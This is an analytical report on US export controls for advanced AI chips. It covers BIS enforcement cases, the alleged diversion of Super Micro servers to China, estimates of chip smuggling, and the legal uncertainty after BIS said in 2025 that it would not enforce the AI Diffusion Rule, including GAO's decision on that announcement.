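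Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, paid more even though the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted that the company had misunderstood the rules. The bureau's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes the case. In September 2020, BIS sent the company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for certain sales to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December. Applied Materials had been building ion implanters, machines that embed charged atoms in silicon, in Massachusetts and shipping them to China. It switched to starting each machine in Massachusetts, sending the unfinished modules and nearly all the remaining parts to South Korea for assembly and testing, and shipping the finished machines to SMIC from there.

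The company's trade specialists thought this work made the machines Korean. They applied the "substantial transformation" test, which customs authorities use to decide where a product comes from, and gave great weight to the hours of labour in Korea. The EAR contain no such test. When the company's software blocked a shipment to SMIC, staff overrode the block if the machine met their checklist. BIS counted 54 illegal shipments and two attempted ones, worth about $126 million in all.

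On 11 February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million. This was twice the value of the transactions, which was the legal maximum, and the second-highest penalty the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had ever imposed, according to its *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The company must also carry out two audits. BIS suspended a three-year denial order, which it can activate if the company fails to pay or complete the audits.

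There is some reason to doubt that the company misunderstood the rules. It had applied for more than 1,100 licences, so it had experience with them, and it stood to lose at least $112 million a year in sales of ion implanters to SMIC. It also had a strong interest in having the settlement describe the violation as an honest mistake, which is not a crime. But even though BIS accepted that the company sincerely believed it needed no licence, the penalty was still the maximum.

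The German manufacturer Bosch fared better because it reported its own violations. BIS fined it about $36 million in June 2026 for unlicensed sales to Huawei, according to Miller & Chevalier. BIS attributed the violations to a small compliance team that lacked the expertise to deal with a new foreign direct product rule. The Justice Department declined to pursue criminal charges, citing Bosch's self-disclosure, cooperation and prompt remedial work.

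A company that reports its own violations can still be fined, even when other companies made the transfers. Exyte, another German company, paid $1.5 million for "causing" 13 transfers of uncontrolled goods to SMIC within China. Independent distributors had made the transfers, and Exyte had reported the violations and cooperated, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99 Related Violations in China* (2026).

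BIS also penalised a much smaller company, Coastal, for selling semiconductor equipment to two SMIC subsidiaries. BIS alleged that Coastal had no formal compliance procedures or was unaware of the licence requirement, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026). It still set a penalty of $1.7 million, but suspended it for a year because Coastal could not easily pay.

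### The prosecution over diverted servers

Diversion means sending goods to a different buyer or country from the one the seller declared. Typically, an intermediary in a country that the goods can be exported to without a licence orders them, claims to be the end user and sends them on.

The largest such case over AI chips became public in March 2026, when the U.S. Department of Justice published *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors announced charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. They did not name or charge the company.

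Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. They allege that many of the servers went on to China without a licence, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. The announcement of 13 May fell within that period, but it is no defence here because nobody disputes that chips sent to China itself needed a licence.

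According to prosecutors, the defendants used false documents to persuade the manufacturer that the Southeast Asian company was the end user. They also allegedly set out thousands of non-working replica servers in warehouses to deceive the manufacturer's auditors, and later used some of them to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection. An end-use check can therefore fail even in the right building if officers only count boxes and compare labels. Testing whether the servers run would expose such fakes.

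The case has not yet gone to trial. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026), and the court has moved his trial to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). In October, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026), including obstruction of justice (Patel, 2026). Chang was a fugitive at the time of the first indictment.

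According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the government added a Chinese national, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, as a defendant on 8 December 2026. He allegedly used his own companies to hide that the orders were for customers in China and for a company called Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors say some of the Chinese customers had ties to the military.

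Smaller cases follow a similar pattern. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, prosecutors accuse three people of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and send them to China through Thailand.

### Budget, staff and inspections

BIS has had more money for this work since 2025. In March of that year, however, the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had approved, or 10.5 percent of the agency's budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. A few months later the administration asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026. Congress provided $235 million, still a 23 percent increase, as Morrison Foerster notes in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

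BIS has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027. According to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, this would pay for 290 more agents, 57 staff to develop leads and support prosecutions, 38 engineers and 40 more export control officers abroad. Miller & Chevalier say the increase would more than double the enforcement team. These posts add up to 425, so the present team probably has fewer people than that, and it covers every controlled product, from aircraft parts to gas masks.

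BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). By the time of its 2027 budget request it had 25 and wanted more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. In recent years BIS has completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year across all goods and countries. At 1,500 checks a year, 25 officers would each have to do more than one a week.

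Nvidia alone ships millions of data-centre chips a year. If a million of them went abroad in batches of 1,000, visiting each batch once would take 1,000 checks, which is most or all of what BIS carries out in a year. Each visit would show only where the chips were on that day. BIS therefore has to choose its targets well, and it relies heavily on manufacturers to check their own customers.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that fines would cover the cost of new agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). In fiscal 2025, Export Enforcement had $87 million in funding and generated $192 million in penalties, $81 million in criminal forfeitures and $5 million in restitution, according to the Lokmat Times. The Bureau of Industry and Security put civil and criminal penalties at about $324 million for calendar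 year 2025, up from $16 million in 2024.

These totals are a poor measure of how much diversion BIS prevents. Cadence's $95 million, for illegal exports that had ended five years earlier, accounts for more than a quarter of the 2025 figure. The totals also depend on who can pay. A trading company set up to divert chips may have closed by the time an agent arrives, while a multinational with a reputation to protect will settle.

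David Peters, who runs Export Enforcement, told Congress that the maximum fines were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026). A simple calculation supports him. If a diverter makes a 50 percent profit on a sale and faces a fine of twice the sale's value, the expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of being caught is above 25 percent. With a few dozen officers abroad, the real chance may well be lower. Prison sentences add to the deterrent, but only for people within reach of American courts.

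### How many chips have been diverted

There is no official count of diverted chips. The best-known estimate, published in 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on partial evidence, such as press reports of individual deals, and on judgements about how much smuggling goes undetected.

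A second approach is to add up documented deals. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000 to $500,000, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 to 27,000 chips. This method gives a minimum, since reporters can count only the deals they find.

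Court cases provide another minimum estimate. At the same prices, the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case would have held about 8,000 to 14,000 chips. The full $2.5 billion would have bought 40,000 to 67,000, though prosecutors have not said that all of them went to China. The court and newspaper figures may overlap, so adding them could count some servers twice.

If the allegations are true, a single network moved about as many chips in a few weeks of 2025 as the think tank's lowest estimate for all of 2024. The lowest estimate therefore looks implausible, unless smuggling grew very quickly between the two years, but the evidence is less useful for judging the highest estimate.

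### What enforcement can and cannot catch

Investigators do best when violators lie about a sale. A buyer who falsely claims to be the end user has to produce orders, emails, shipping papers and payments to support the claim, and these may contradict one another. An informant, a bank or a visit that finds an empty warehouse can expose the arrangement. The lies also help prosecutors prove wilfulness, because people who believe a sale is legal rarely go to such trouble to hide it.

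A sale that both sides openly believe to be lawful leaves no signs of concealment. Suppose that in late 2025 a server maker sold Blackwell chips to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, and both had concluded from the May announcement that they needed no licence. The invoice would name the real buyer, and an officer visiting the data centre would find the servers running. The seller would not voluntarily disclose the sale under section 764.5, because it wouldn't think it had violated anything. A BIS analyst could still trace the buyer to its Chinese parent, but whether the sale was illegal would depend on what the rule required at the time. Without evidence that the seller knew it was breaking the law, prosecutors would have no criminal case.

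BIS might still have a civil case, as it did against Applied Materials, but that company had received a letter telling it that it needed a licence. Explaining the rules is the more usual way to prevent honest mistakes, but government training and outreach have slowed as penalties have risen, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. Mondaq found nothing in BIS's statement on its 2027 budget about expanding guidance or support for exporters.

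## How the May 2025 announcement put a licence requirement in doubt

A few lines of the EAR determine whether a server maker broke the law in late 2025 by selling Blackwell chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule that merged those lines into a much broader licence requirement. Four months later, it announced that it would not enforce that rule.

### The requirement in its 2023 form

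The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first put the headquarters-based licence requirement in § 744.23(a)(3) of the Export Administration Regulations, a provision that took effect on 17 November 2023. Section 742.6 required licences for exports to destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so § 744.23(a)(3) covered exports to other destinations when the recipient had a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating in a country that § 742.6 did not cover.

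This version covered both ".a" and ".b" items, but it applied only if the exporter had "knowledge" that the item was going to such a company. A seller that asked the right questions and got convincing false answers had therefore not violated § 744.23. Exporters lost that protection for ".a" items when BIS moved the requirement to § 742.6, where it has no knowledge condition.

### The structure of the AI Diffusion Rule

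The AI Diffusion Rule covered much more than sales to Chinese buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in the preamble that large clusters of chips could be diverted or misused almost anywhere, and that it needed to see who was buying them. The rule therefore required a licence to send ".a" chips to any country, but relaxed this to different degrees for three groups of countries.

- **Eighteen allies and partners**, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy without a licence if they certified, among other things, that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group.
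- **D:5 countries and Macau.** BIS made "no changes to the strict rules" for these destinations and kept the presumption of denial.
- **Everyone else**, including Malaysia, but also Poland and Switzerland. A buyer could receive chips with a combined TPP of 26.9 million a year without a licence, which is about 1,700 H200s. For larger orders, BIS would presume approval until the country had reached 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. It would then refuse further applications.

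A country in the last group could double its allocation by giving the United States security assurances. Data-centre companies that met detailed security standards could also apply for "validated end user" status. A company with this status for one country could have the equivalent of about 320,000 H200s there by 2027, and these chips did not count towards the country's allocation.

The rule also controlled the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It widened the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips from the three country groups to the whole world, which matters for servers built in Taiwan.

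Subsidiaries of Chinese companies did not qualify for any of the relaxations for buyers of data-centre chips. The exceptions for allies and for small orders excluded them, and BIS would review their licence applications under a presumption of denial wherever the subsidiaries were located.

### What happened to the older requirement

Once every foreign sale of a ".a" chip needed a licence, BIS had no use for a separate clause about sales to Chinese subsidiaries. It cut ".a" items out of § 744.23(a)(3) and left the ".b" items there:

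| Sale | Licence requirement in 2023 | After the AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| ".a" chip to China or another D:1, D:4 or D:5 country | § 742.6, by destination | § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), worldwide |
| ".a" chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere | § 744.23(a)(3), by headquarters | § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), worldwide |
| ".a" chip to any other company elsewhere | None | § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), worldwide |
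| ".b" chip to China or another D:1, D:4 or D:5 country | § 742.6, by destination | § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(B), by destination |
| ".b" chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere | § 744.23(a)(3), by headquarters | § 744.23(a)(3)(i)(A), by headquarters |
| ".b" chip to any other company elsewhere | None | None |

The table leaves out the close partners that BIS exempted from the destination-based controls, and any controls that apply for other reasons, such as the Entity List.

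The worldwide clause requires a licence for exports "to or within any destination worldwide" and does not mention headquarters. BIS kept the words about headquarters in the review policy for ".a" chips and in the limits on licence exceptions. But those provisions matter only if another provision already requires a licence.

Suppose a town bans lorries from parking on its high street, then replaces that rule with a ban on all parking. The next mayor tells the police not to enforce the new ban. It is now clear that cars can park there, but unclear whether lorries can. The only ban that applies to lorries is the one the police have been told not to enforce, but the mayor has never said that lorries may park there.

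The licence requirement for ".b" chips remained clear because their headquarters condition still had its own clause. The AI Diffusion Rule had also rewritten that clause, to remove the ".a" items, but it left the duty for ".b" items unchanged and unconnected to the worldwide requirement. As a result, after May 2025 a seller clearly needed a licence to send a weaker chip to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but could reasonably wonder whether it needed one for a stronger chip.

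### What BIS announced

BIS issued the press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) two days before exporters had to start complying with the rule. In the operative sentence, BIS said that Kessler, the under secretary, had instructed enforcement officials "not to enforce the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule". BIS also said that it planned to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and would issue a replacement later.

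The Commerce Department objected that the rule burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries it had "downgraded" to a second tier. Neither objection has much to do with Chinese subsidiaries. Kessler added that the administration would share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it "out of the hands of our adversaries".

BIS did not mention the headquarters-based requirement. It also did not say whether exporters should go back to the EAR as they stood before January, or whether any part of the AI Diffusion Rule still applied. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that BIS had given no timetable for the replacement and had not described its contents. BIS revised the press release within three days, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues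 New Guidance* (2025), but the version on its website still doesn't make clear which requirements apply.

BIS published three guidance documents with the press release, and Akin Gump summarised each of them.

The first was a policy statement about training AI models for companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. Under it, an exporter may need a licence to supply chips to anyone in any country if it knows that the recipient will use them to train a model for such a company and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same applies to transferring chips already abroad and to Americans who help with the training. BIS warned that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List for such work even if they had not violated the EAR.

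The second was advice on preventing diversion. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, counted 11 warning signs and seven checks in it. The checks include finding out who owns a customer and whether its data centre could run the chips it had ordered.

The third concerned chips designed in China. BIS said Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had probably been made in violation of American export controls, so a company using them might itself violate the EAR. It made an exception for companies that obtained a chip only to test what it could do.

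An exporter with a Chinese customer in Malaysia would have found mixed evidence in these documents about whether it needed a licence. The advice to check ownership makes more sense if a Chinese parent can trigger a licence requirement, though ownership also helps exporters spot diversion. But in the policy statement, BIS tied the licence requirement to military intelligence and weapons, so a reader could infer that a sale to an ordinary Chinese internet company's subsidiary was acceptable. However, BIS was mainly addressing cloud companies that train models for Chinese customers, and a licence requirement for those companies could coexist with a broader one for direct sales to Chinese subsidiaries.

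### Forty-five countries and the rest of the world

Most readers took the instruction not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule to mean that BIS had dropped the new worldwide licence requirement but would keep enforcing the controls that applied before January 2025 to about 45 countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. These included China and Russia but also Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Hardly anyone read the instruction literally. That reading would have removed the licence requirement for exporting even the most powerful chips to China, because the rule had also replaced the older destination-based requirement for ".a" items.

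The questions that companies sent to BIS fit this reading. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the questions were about Chinese-owned companies outside the destinations for which exports had needed a licence before the AI Diffusion Rule. The companies asking apparently assumed that the controls on those destinations continued.

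Elsewhere, BIS had clearly given up the licence requirement for ordinary local buyers, but it had said nothing about local subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring later wrote that the announcement had left the trade community unsure whether the controls on such companies "had also been suspended". Morrison Foerster described a more general lack of clarity about parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that had restated earlier BIS positions.

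### One sale at five dates

Suppose an American company builds a server with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and ships it from California to a data-centre company in Malaysia. The buyer's parent has its headquarters in Beijing, and the seller knows this. Neither company is on the Entity List or has any connection with the Chinese military. Blackwell data-centre chips such as the B200 are in the more powerful class, so the server falls under 4A090.a. (Blackwell chips were not on sale in 2023, but servers with Nvidia's H100 were in the same class.)

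| Date | State of the rules | Did the sale need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Headquarters-based requirement in § 744.23(a)(3) | Yes |
| February 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule in effect, but exporters need not comply until 15 May | Yes, under the earlier text |
| June 2025 | Worldwide requirement in § 742.6, in a rule that BIS has said it will not enforce | Disputed |
| June 2026 | Same text, with guidance that BIS still requires a licence for Chinese subsidiaries | Yes, according to BIS |
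| December 2026 | Separate licence requirement for Malaysia | Yes |

In December 2023, the seller needed a licence only because the buyer's parent company was in Beijing. It could have sold the same server to a Malaysian-owned company without one.

The sensible reading is that in February 2025 exporters still had to follow the old text of § 744.23, which covered ".a" items, and that they had to do so until May. The AI Diffusion Rule had removed those items from § 744.23 when it took effect on 13 January, but BIS had postponed compliance with all the changes to the chip controls, including that removal. A very literal reading would leave a four-month gap in which § 744.23 no longer covered the items and exporters did not yet have to comply with the new worldwide requirement.

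By June 2026, BIS had explicitly stated in guidance that its non-enforcement policy did not extend to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) told exporters not to treat the policy as a "blanket safe harbor".

By December 2026 the sale needed a licence for another reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule required one for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, so the seller now needs a licence even if the buyer's parent company is based in Malaysia rather than China. The rule excludes American companies and their subsidiaries.

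### The case that the requirement had lapsed

A seller who believed in June 2025 that it needed no licence could rely on the text of the EAR. Only the worldwide clause required one for an ordinary sale of a ".a" chip to Malaysia. BIS had created that clause in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had now told its officials not to enforce, without listing any exceptions. The older clause no longer covered ".a" items, and BIS had not restored that coverage, which would normally require another rule.

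The seller could also point out that the worldwide clause does not distinguish between buyers. BIS included a condition about headquarters for ".b" chips, in the licence exceptions and in the review policy, but not in this clause. An exporter would have to read that condition into the clause for it to cover the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company but not a Malaysian-owned company.

BIS's later descriptions of the announcement give this reading some support. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS wrote that it had decided in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert on the guidance, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, also referred to "certain new compliance requirements". This wording is narrower than the press release's instruction, which covered the whole rule. In November 2026, BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has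 never been enforced", yet the guidance relies on a paragraph that the rule had added to the EAR. The two statements are compatible only if "the AI Diffusion Rule" means the duties that were new in it.

### The case that it continued

The best argument that the sale to the Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence is that BIS removed ".a" chips from § 744.23 only because the worldwide clause, added in the same rule, would cover them. If exporters should follow that rule, the sale needed a licence under the worldwide clause. If they should disregard the rule, they should disregard the deletion too, and the sale needed a licence under the 2023 text. The seller can conclude that it needed no licence only by applying the deletion without the clause that replaced the old requirement.

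A defender of the lapse reading can answer that non-enforcement has this effect. A rescission would have restored the old text, but BIS had not yet rescinded anything. It had left the EAR as it was, with the old text still deleted, and told its officials not to enforce the new requirement.

But the same reasoning would have allowed the seller to ship the server straight to the parent in Beijing, because the worldwide clause had also replaced the destination-based requirement for ".a" chips. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to interpret the announcement in light of its purpose, which BIS had said included keeping the technology from adversaries. BIS probably did not mean to free Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries from a control that it still applied to the parents.

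The wording of the press release also slightly supports the view that the headquarters-based licence requirement remained in force. BIS referred to compliance requirements due to begin on 15 May and complained that "these new requirements" would have burdened companies, whereas the headquarters-based requirement was already 18 months old. BIS had also described the AI Diffusion Rule from the start as an expansion of existing controls, which suggests that it never thought the old requirement would disappear along with the new ones.

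Under the continuity reading, a seller of ".a" chips had to treat the Chinese subsidiary differently from its Malaysian neighbour, but no sentence to that effect was in force in June 2025. Someone who compared the 2023 and 2025 texts could work out why BIS might still require a licence, but a sales manager who had read only the current EAR and the press release might easily have missed it. This affects how much blame a seller deserves, even if BIS is right about the law.

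Alternatively, the announcement may have had no legal effect. In that case, every foreign sale of a ".a" chip in June 2025 needed a licence unless one of the rule's exceptions applied, and BIS had merely chosen not to punish most violations. According to Rosenbaum and Levitt, GAO decided in May 2026 that the announcement was a rule, which could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress.

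### Servers shipped from Taiwan

The server in the example leaves from California, so it is certainly subject to the EAR. But the argument that a licence was necessary either way would be weaker if a Taiwanese company had built the server in Taiwan and shipped it directly to Malaysia.

The 2023 requirement applied only to items "subject to the EAR". Before January 2025, the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips covered finished chips and servers going to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and Malaysia is in none of them. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced those groups with the word "worldwide". An exporter who went back to the earlier text in June 2025 would therefore also have been using the narrower foreign direct product rule. Section 744.23 might then not have covered a server made entirely outside the United States, unless the server was subject to the EAR for some other reason,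 such as the American parts it contained.

BIS would probably reject this conclusion. In the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule it described the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies as "worldwide", and in the 2026 guidance it said exporters needed a licence for sales to these companies anywhere outside the United States. But it did not explain in the guidance which version of the foreign direct product rule had applied in the meantime. It kept the worldwide version when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, which removes the problem for later sales.

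### Why direct sales by Nvidia and AMD were different

Nvidia did not have to resolve any of this before selling directly to a Chinese subsidiary, because the letter it received in April 2025 imposed a separate licence requirement. The terms of that requirement also fit Blackwell chips. It did not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS did not withdraw it by announcing that it would not enforce the rule. If AMD's requirement had the same scope as Nvidia's, it also covered AMD's direct sales of more powerful chips to Chinese subsidiaries.

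The company in the example bought its chips from Nvidia and exported the finished server itself, so Nvidia's letter did not cover the sale to Malaysia. Without a letter of its own, the company had to work out from the EAR and the press release whether it needed a licence.

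## Whether a press release can suspend a rule

Agencies routinely choose which violations to pursue, and they don't need permission from Congress. But announcing that a whole rule will go unenforced, as BIS did in May 2025, comes close to repealing it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) decided that the announcement was itself a rule, which BIS should have sent to Congress.

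### The Congressional Review Act

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to the House, the Senate and the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, before the rule can take effect. BIS must do this even though it is exempt from taking public comments. Congress then has 60 days, not counting longer recesses, to start a special procedure for disapproving the rule. In the Senate, 30 members can force a resolution out of committee, and opponents cannot filibuster it. If both chambers pass the resolution and the President signs it, or Congress overrides a veto, the rule loses all force, and the agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same form".

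The Act borrows its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act. Broadly, a rule is any agency statement about the future that carries out, interprets or lays down law or policy. An agency can therefore make a rule without calling it one or publishing it in the Federal Register. The Act has three exceptions:

- rules that apply only to particular parties
- rules about the agency's own management or staff
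- rules about the agency's organisation, procedure or practice that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders

An "is informed" letter to one chipmaker would probably fall under the exception for particular parties. In 2018, GAO applied the exception for procedure to a Social Security manual that told hearing staff how to use information from the internet.

### Warren's request and Commerce's reply

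Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked GAO on 19 November 2025 whether the May announcement was a rule. GAO wrote to the Commerce Department in December, received its answer on 30 January 2026 and issued the decision, B-337935, on 12 May.

Commerce argued that the press release was not a final action, because it only began a process that would end in a formal rescission. It also argued that the instruction to enforcement staff merely informed the public how the agency intended to use its discretion.

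Commerce's argument about finality relied on *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. Under the test in that case, an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO replied that courts use this test to decide when a private party can sue, and that it has no bearing on when Congress can review a rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* gives Commerce some support, because it also limits the Act to final agency action and follows the courts' reading of the Administrative Procedure Act.

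GAO applied its own precedents on finality instead of relying on that reply, and it reached a different conclusion about each of the two things BIS had announced.

The planned rescission was not ripe for review. BIS had taken none of the steps needed to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The press release also existed in two versions, a web page in which BIS had "announced" a rescission and a PDF dated one day earlier in which it had "initiated" one. In 2024, GAO had similarly found that draft guidance from a standards agency was not a rule because the agency was still collecting comments and planned to revise it.

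BIS's refusal to enforce was final. The agency had not asked for comments or called it a draft, and its staff had nothing left to decide before acting on it.

### Enforcement discretion

GAO considered Commerce's argument about discretion when it applied the exception for procedure and practice. It accepted that an instruction to enforcement staff concerns an agency's practice, so the decision depended on whether the instruction substantially affected outsiders. Commerce cited two earlier cases in which GAO had found that a change in enforcement did not substantially affect them.

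In 2018 GAO considered a Justice Department memorandum that adopted a "zero-tolerance" policy of prosecuting people who crossed the border illegally. GAO reasoned that the memorandum changed only how prosecutors spent their time, because crossing illegally was already a crime. In 2023 it took a similar view of the Department of Homeland Security's decision to end a programme that sent some migrants to Mexico to await their hearings, because immigration law still determined who could stay in the country.

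GAO also distinguished a January 2024 decision, though that one is harder to tell apart from the BIS case. When student-loan payments resumed after the pandemic, the Department of Education announced a twelve-month "on-ramp" during which it would not consider borrowers in default or report them to credit bureaus for missing payments. GAO had found that the on-ramp was only procedural because borrowers still owed the money.

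GAO started from the premise that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in force, so exporters, like borrowers, still had their duties on paper. But a borrower who skipped payments accumulated interest and faced the usual penalties after a year, whereas an exporter who shipped a chip to Poland without a licence faced no consequences, and BIS gave no date on which that would change.

GAO instead followed *National Credit Union Administration* (2026), its January decision on credit unions. The regulator had announced that credit unions with more than $1 billion in assets no longer had to disclose their income from overdraft fees. GAO found that the announcement was a rule because it changed what credit unions had to do and encouraged them to change how they operated. Unlike that regulator, BIS left its requirement in place, but GAO considered a blanket promise not to enforce it to have much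 the same effect as withdrawing it.

Commerce's description of the policy helped GAO reach this conclusion. The department had told GAO that not enforcing the rule would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with the policy being an internal matter with little effect outside the agency.

### What follows from the decision

If GAO is right, the announcement could not legally take effect, because BIS had not submitted it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still in force and advised exporters to keep checking their sales against it. GAO has no power to order BIS to submit the announcement, and it did not decide that any particular sale was illegal or that BIS had to punish anyone.

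It is also unclear what it means for a non-enforcement policy not to take effect. An agency can stop enforcing a rule without any legal act by telling its staff to bring no cases, and the Commerce Department could have done so here without telling the public.

GAO did not discuss Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but its decision gives some support to both sides of that dispute. GAO wrote that BIS's directive "effectively sets aside the AI Diffusion Rule's revisions to EAR". One of those revisions deleted ".a" chips from § 744.23, so this wording supports the view that the 2023 requirement still applied. But GAO also listed licences for advanced chips among the requirements that BIS had suspended, and it made no exception for Chinese-owned buyers. Nobody had asked GAO about these subsidiaries, so I would give neither passage much weight.

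### Whether a court could enforce it

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, and its opinions don't bind agencies or courts. The Department of Transportation (2025) told its staff that GAO decisions are "instructive" on what counts as a rule, alongside case law and scholarship. Congress doesn't always follow them. In 2025 GAO concluded that the federal waivers allowing California to set its own vehicle-emission standards were not rules, but Congress used the Congressional Review Act to overturn the waivers anyway.

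Section 805 of the Act bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under the Act. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question read this as barring claims that an agency failed to submit a rule to Congress. A few district courts have disagreed, including one that let a company facing an enforcement action argue that the agency had never submitted the rule it was enforcing.

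*Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, would make it hard to challenge the non-enforcement policy directly. Death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had not approved for that use. The agency refused, and the Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such refusals. It reasoned that an agency has to weigh its resources, its priorities and its chances of winning, and that it does not coerce anyone when it declines to act.

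The Court left open whether judges could review a general policy so extreme that the agency had abdicated its responsibilities under a statute. Lower courts have also been more willing to review a general enforcement policy than a decision about one case. BIS's announcement was general, but Congress never required worldwide licensing of AI chips, and BIS kept enforcing its controls on China, so it would be hard to show that BIS had abdicated a statutory duty.

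Two further obstacles make a successful suit unlikely. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's export-control work from the judicial-review chapter of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency. A challenger would also have to show that the policy had injured it, and most companies affected by the AI Diffusion Rule were glad to be rid of it. A court is more likely to face the issue if the government brings a case against an exporter.

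### Exporters who relied on the announcement

Pillsbury thought companies could arguably claim to have relied on the press release, but still saw a risk because the government has five years to bring a case. A later administration could take a different view of sales made in 2025.

Ordinary estoppel, which bars people from going back on statements they led others to rely on, rarely works against the federal government. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy employee lost six months of disability benefits after following incorrect official advice about how much he could earn. The Supreme Court ruled against him and noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

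Defendants facing punishment have better arguments. In a 1973 pollution case against the Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation, the Supreme Court held that the company should have been allowed to show that the government's own regulations had misled it about what was illegal. In 2012 the Court set aside findings against two broadcasters because the Federal Communications Commission had not given them fair notice of its indecency policy. Prosecutors would also have to prove wilfulness, which would be very hard if the exporter had honestly believed the press release.

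The strength of these arguments depends on the sale. A company that sold servers to a Malaysian-owned buyer in June 2025 did what BIS had publicly said it would not punish, so a penalty would look unfair. If the buyer had a parent company in Beijing, BIS could answer that it had never promised to tolerate such sales and that the seller had misread the announcement. The seller could reply that BIS had listed no exceptions. By July 2026 the seller could no longer make that argument, because BIS had published its guidance.

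If the AI Diffusion Rule was in force all along, companies that handled the servers later, such as a repair company or a bank, could also be at risk over a sale they had no part in. Pillsbury mentions General Prohibition 10, the EAR's ban on knowingly dealing with illegally exported goods. GAO's decision made the risk slightly harder to dismiss, even though BIS had shown no interest in pursuing such cases.

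### What Commerce and Congress did next

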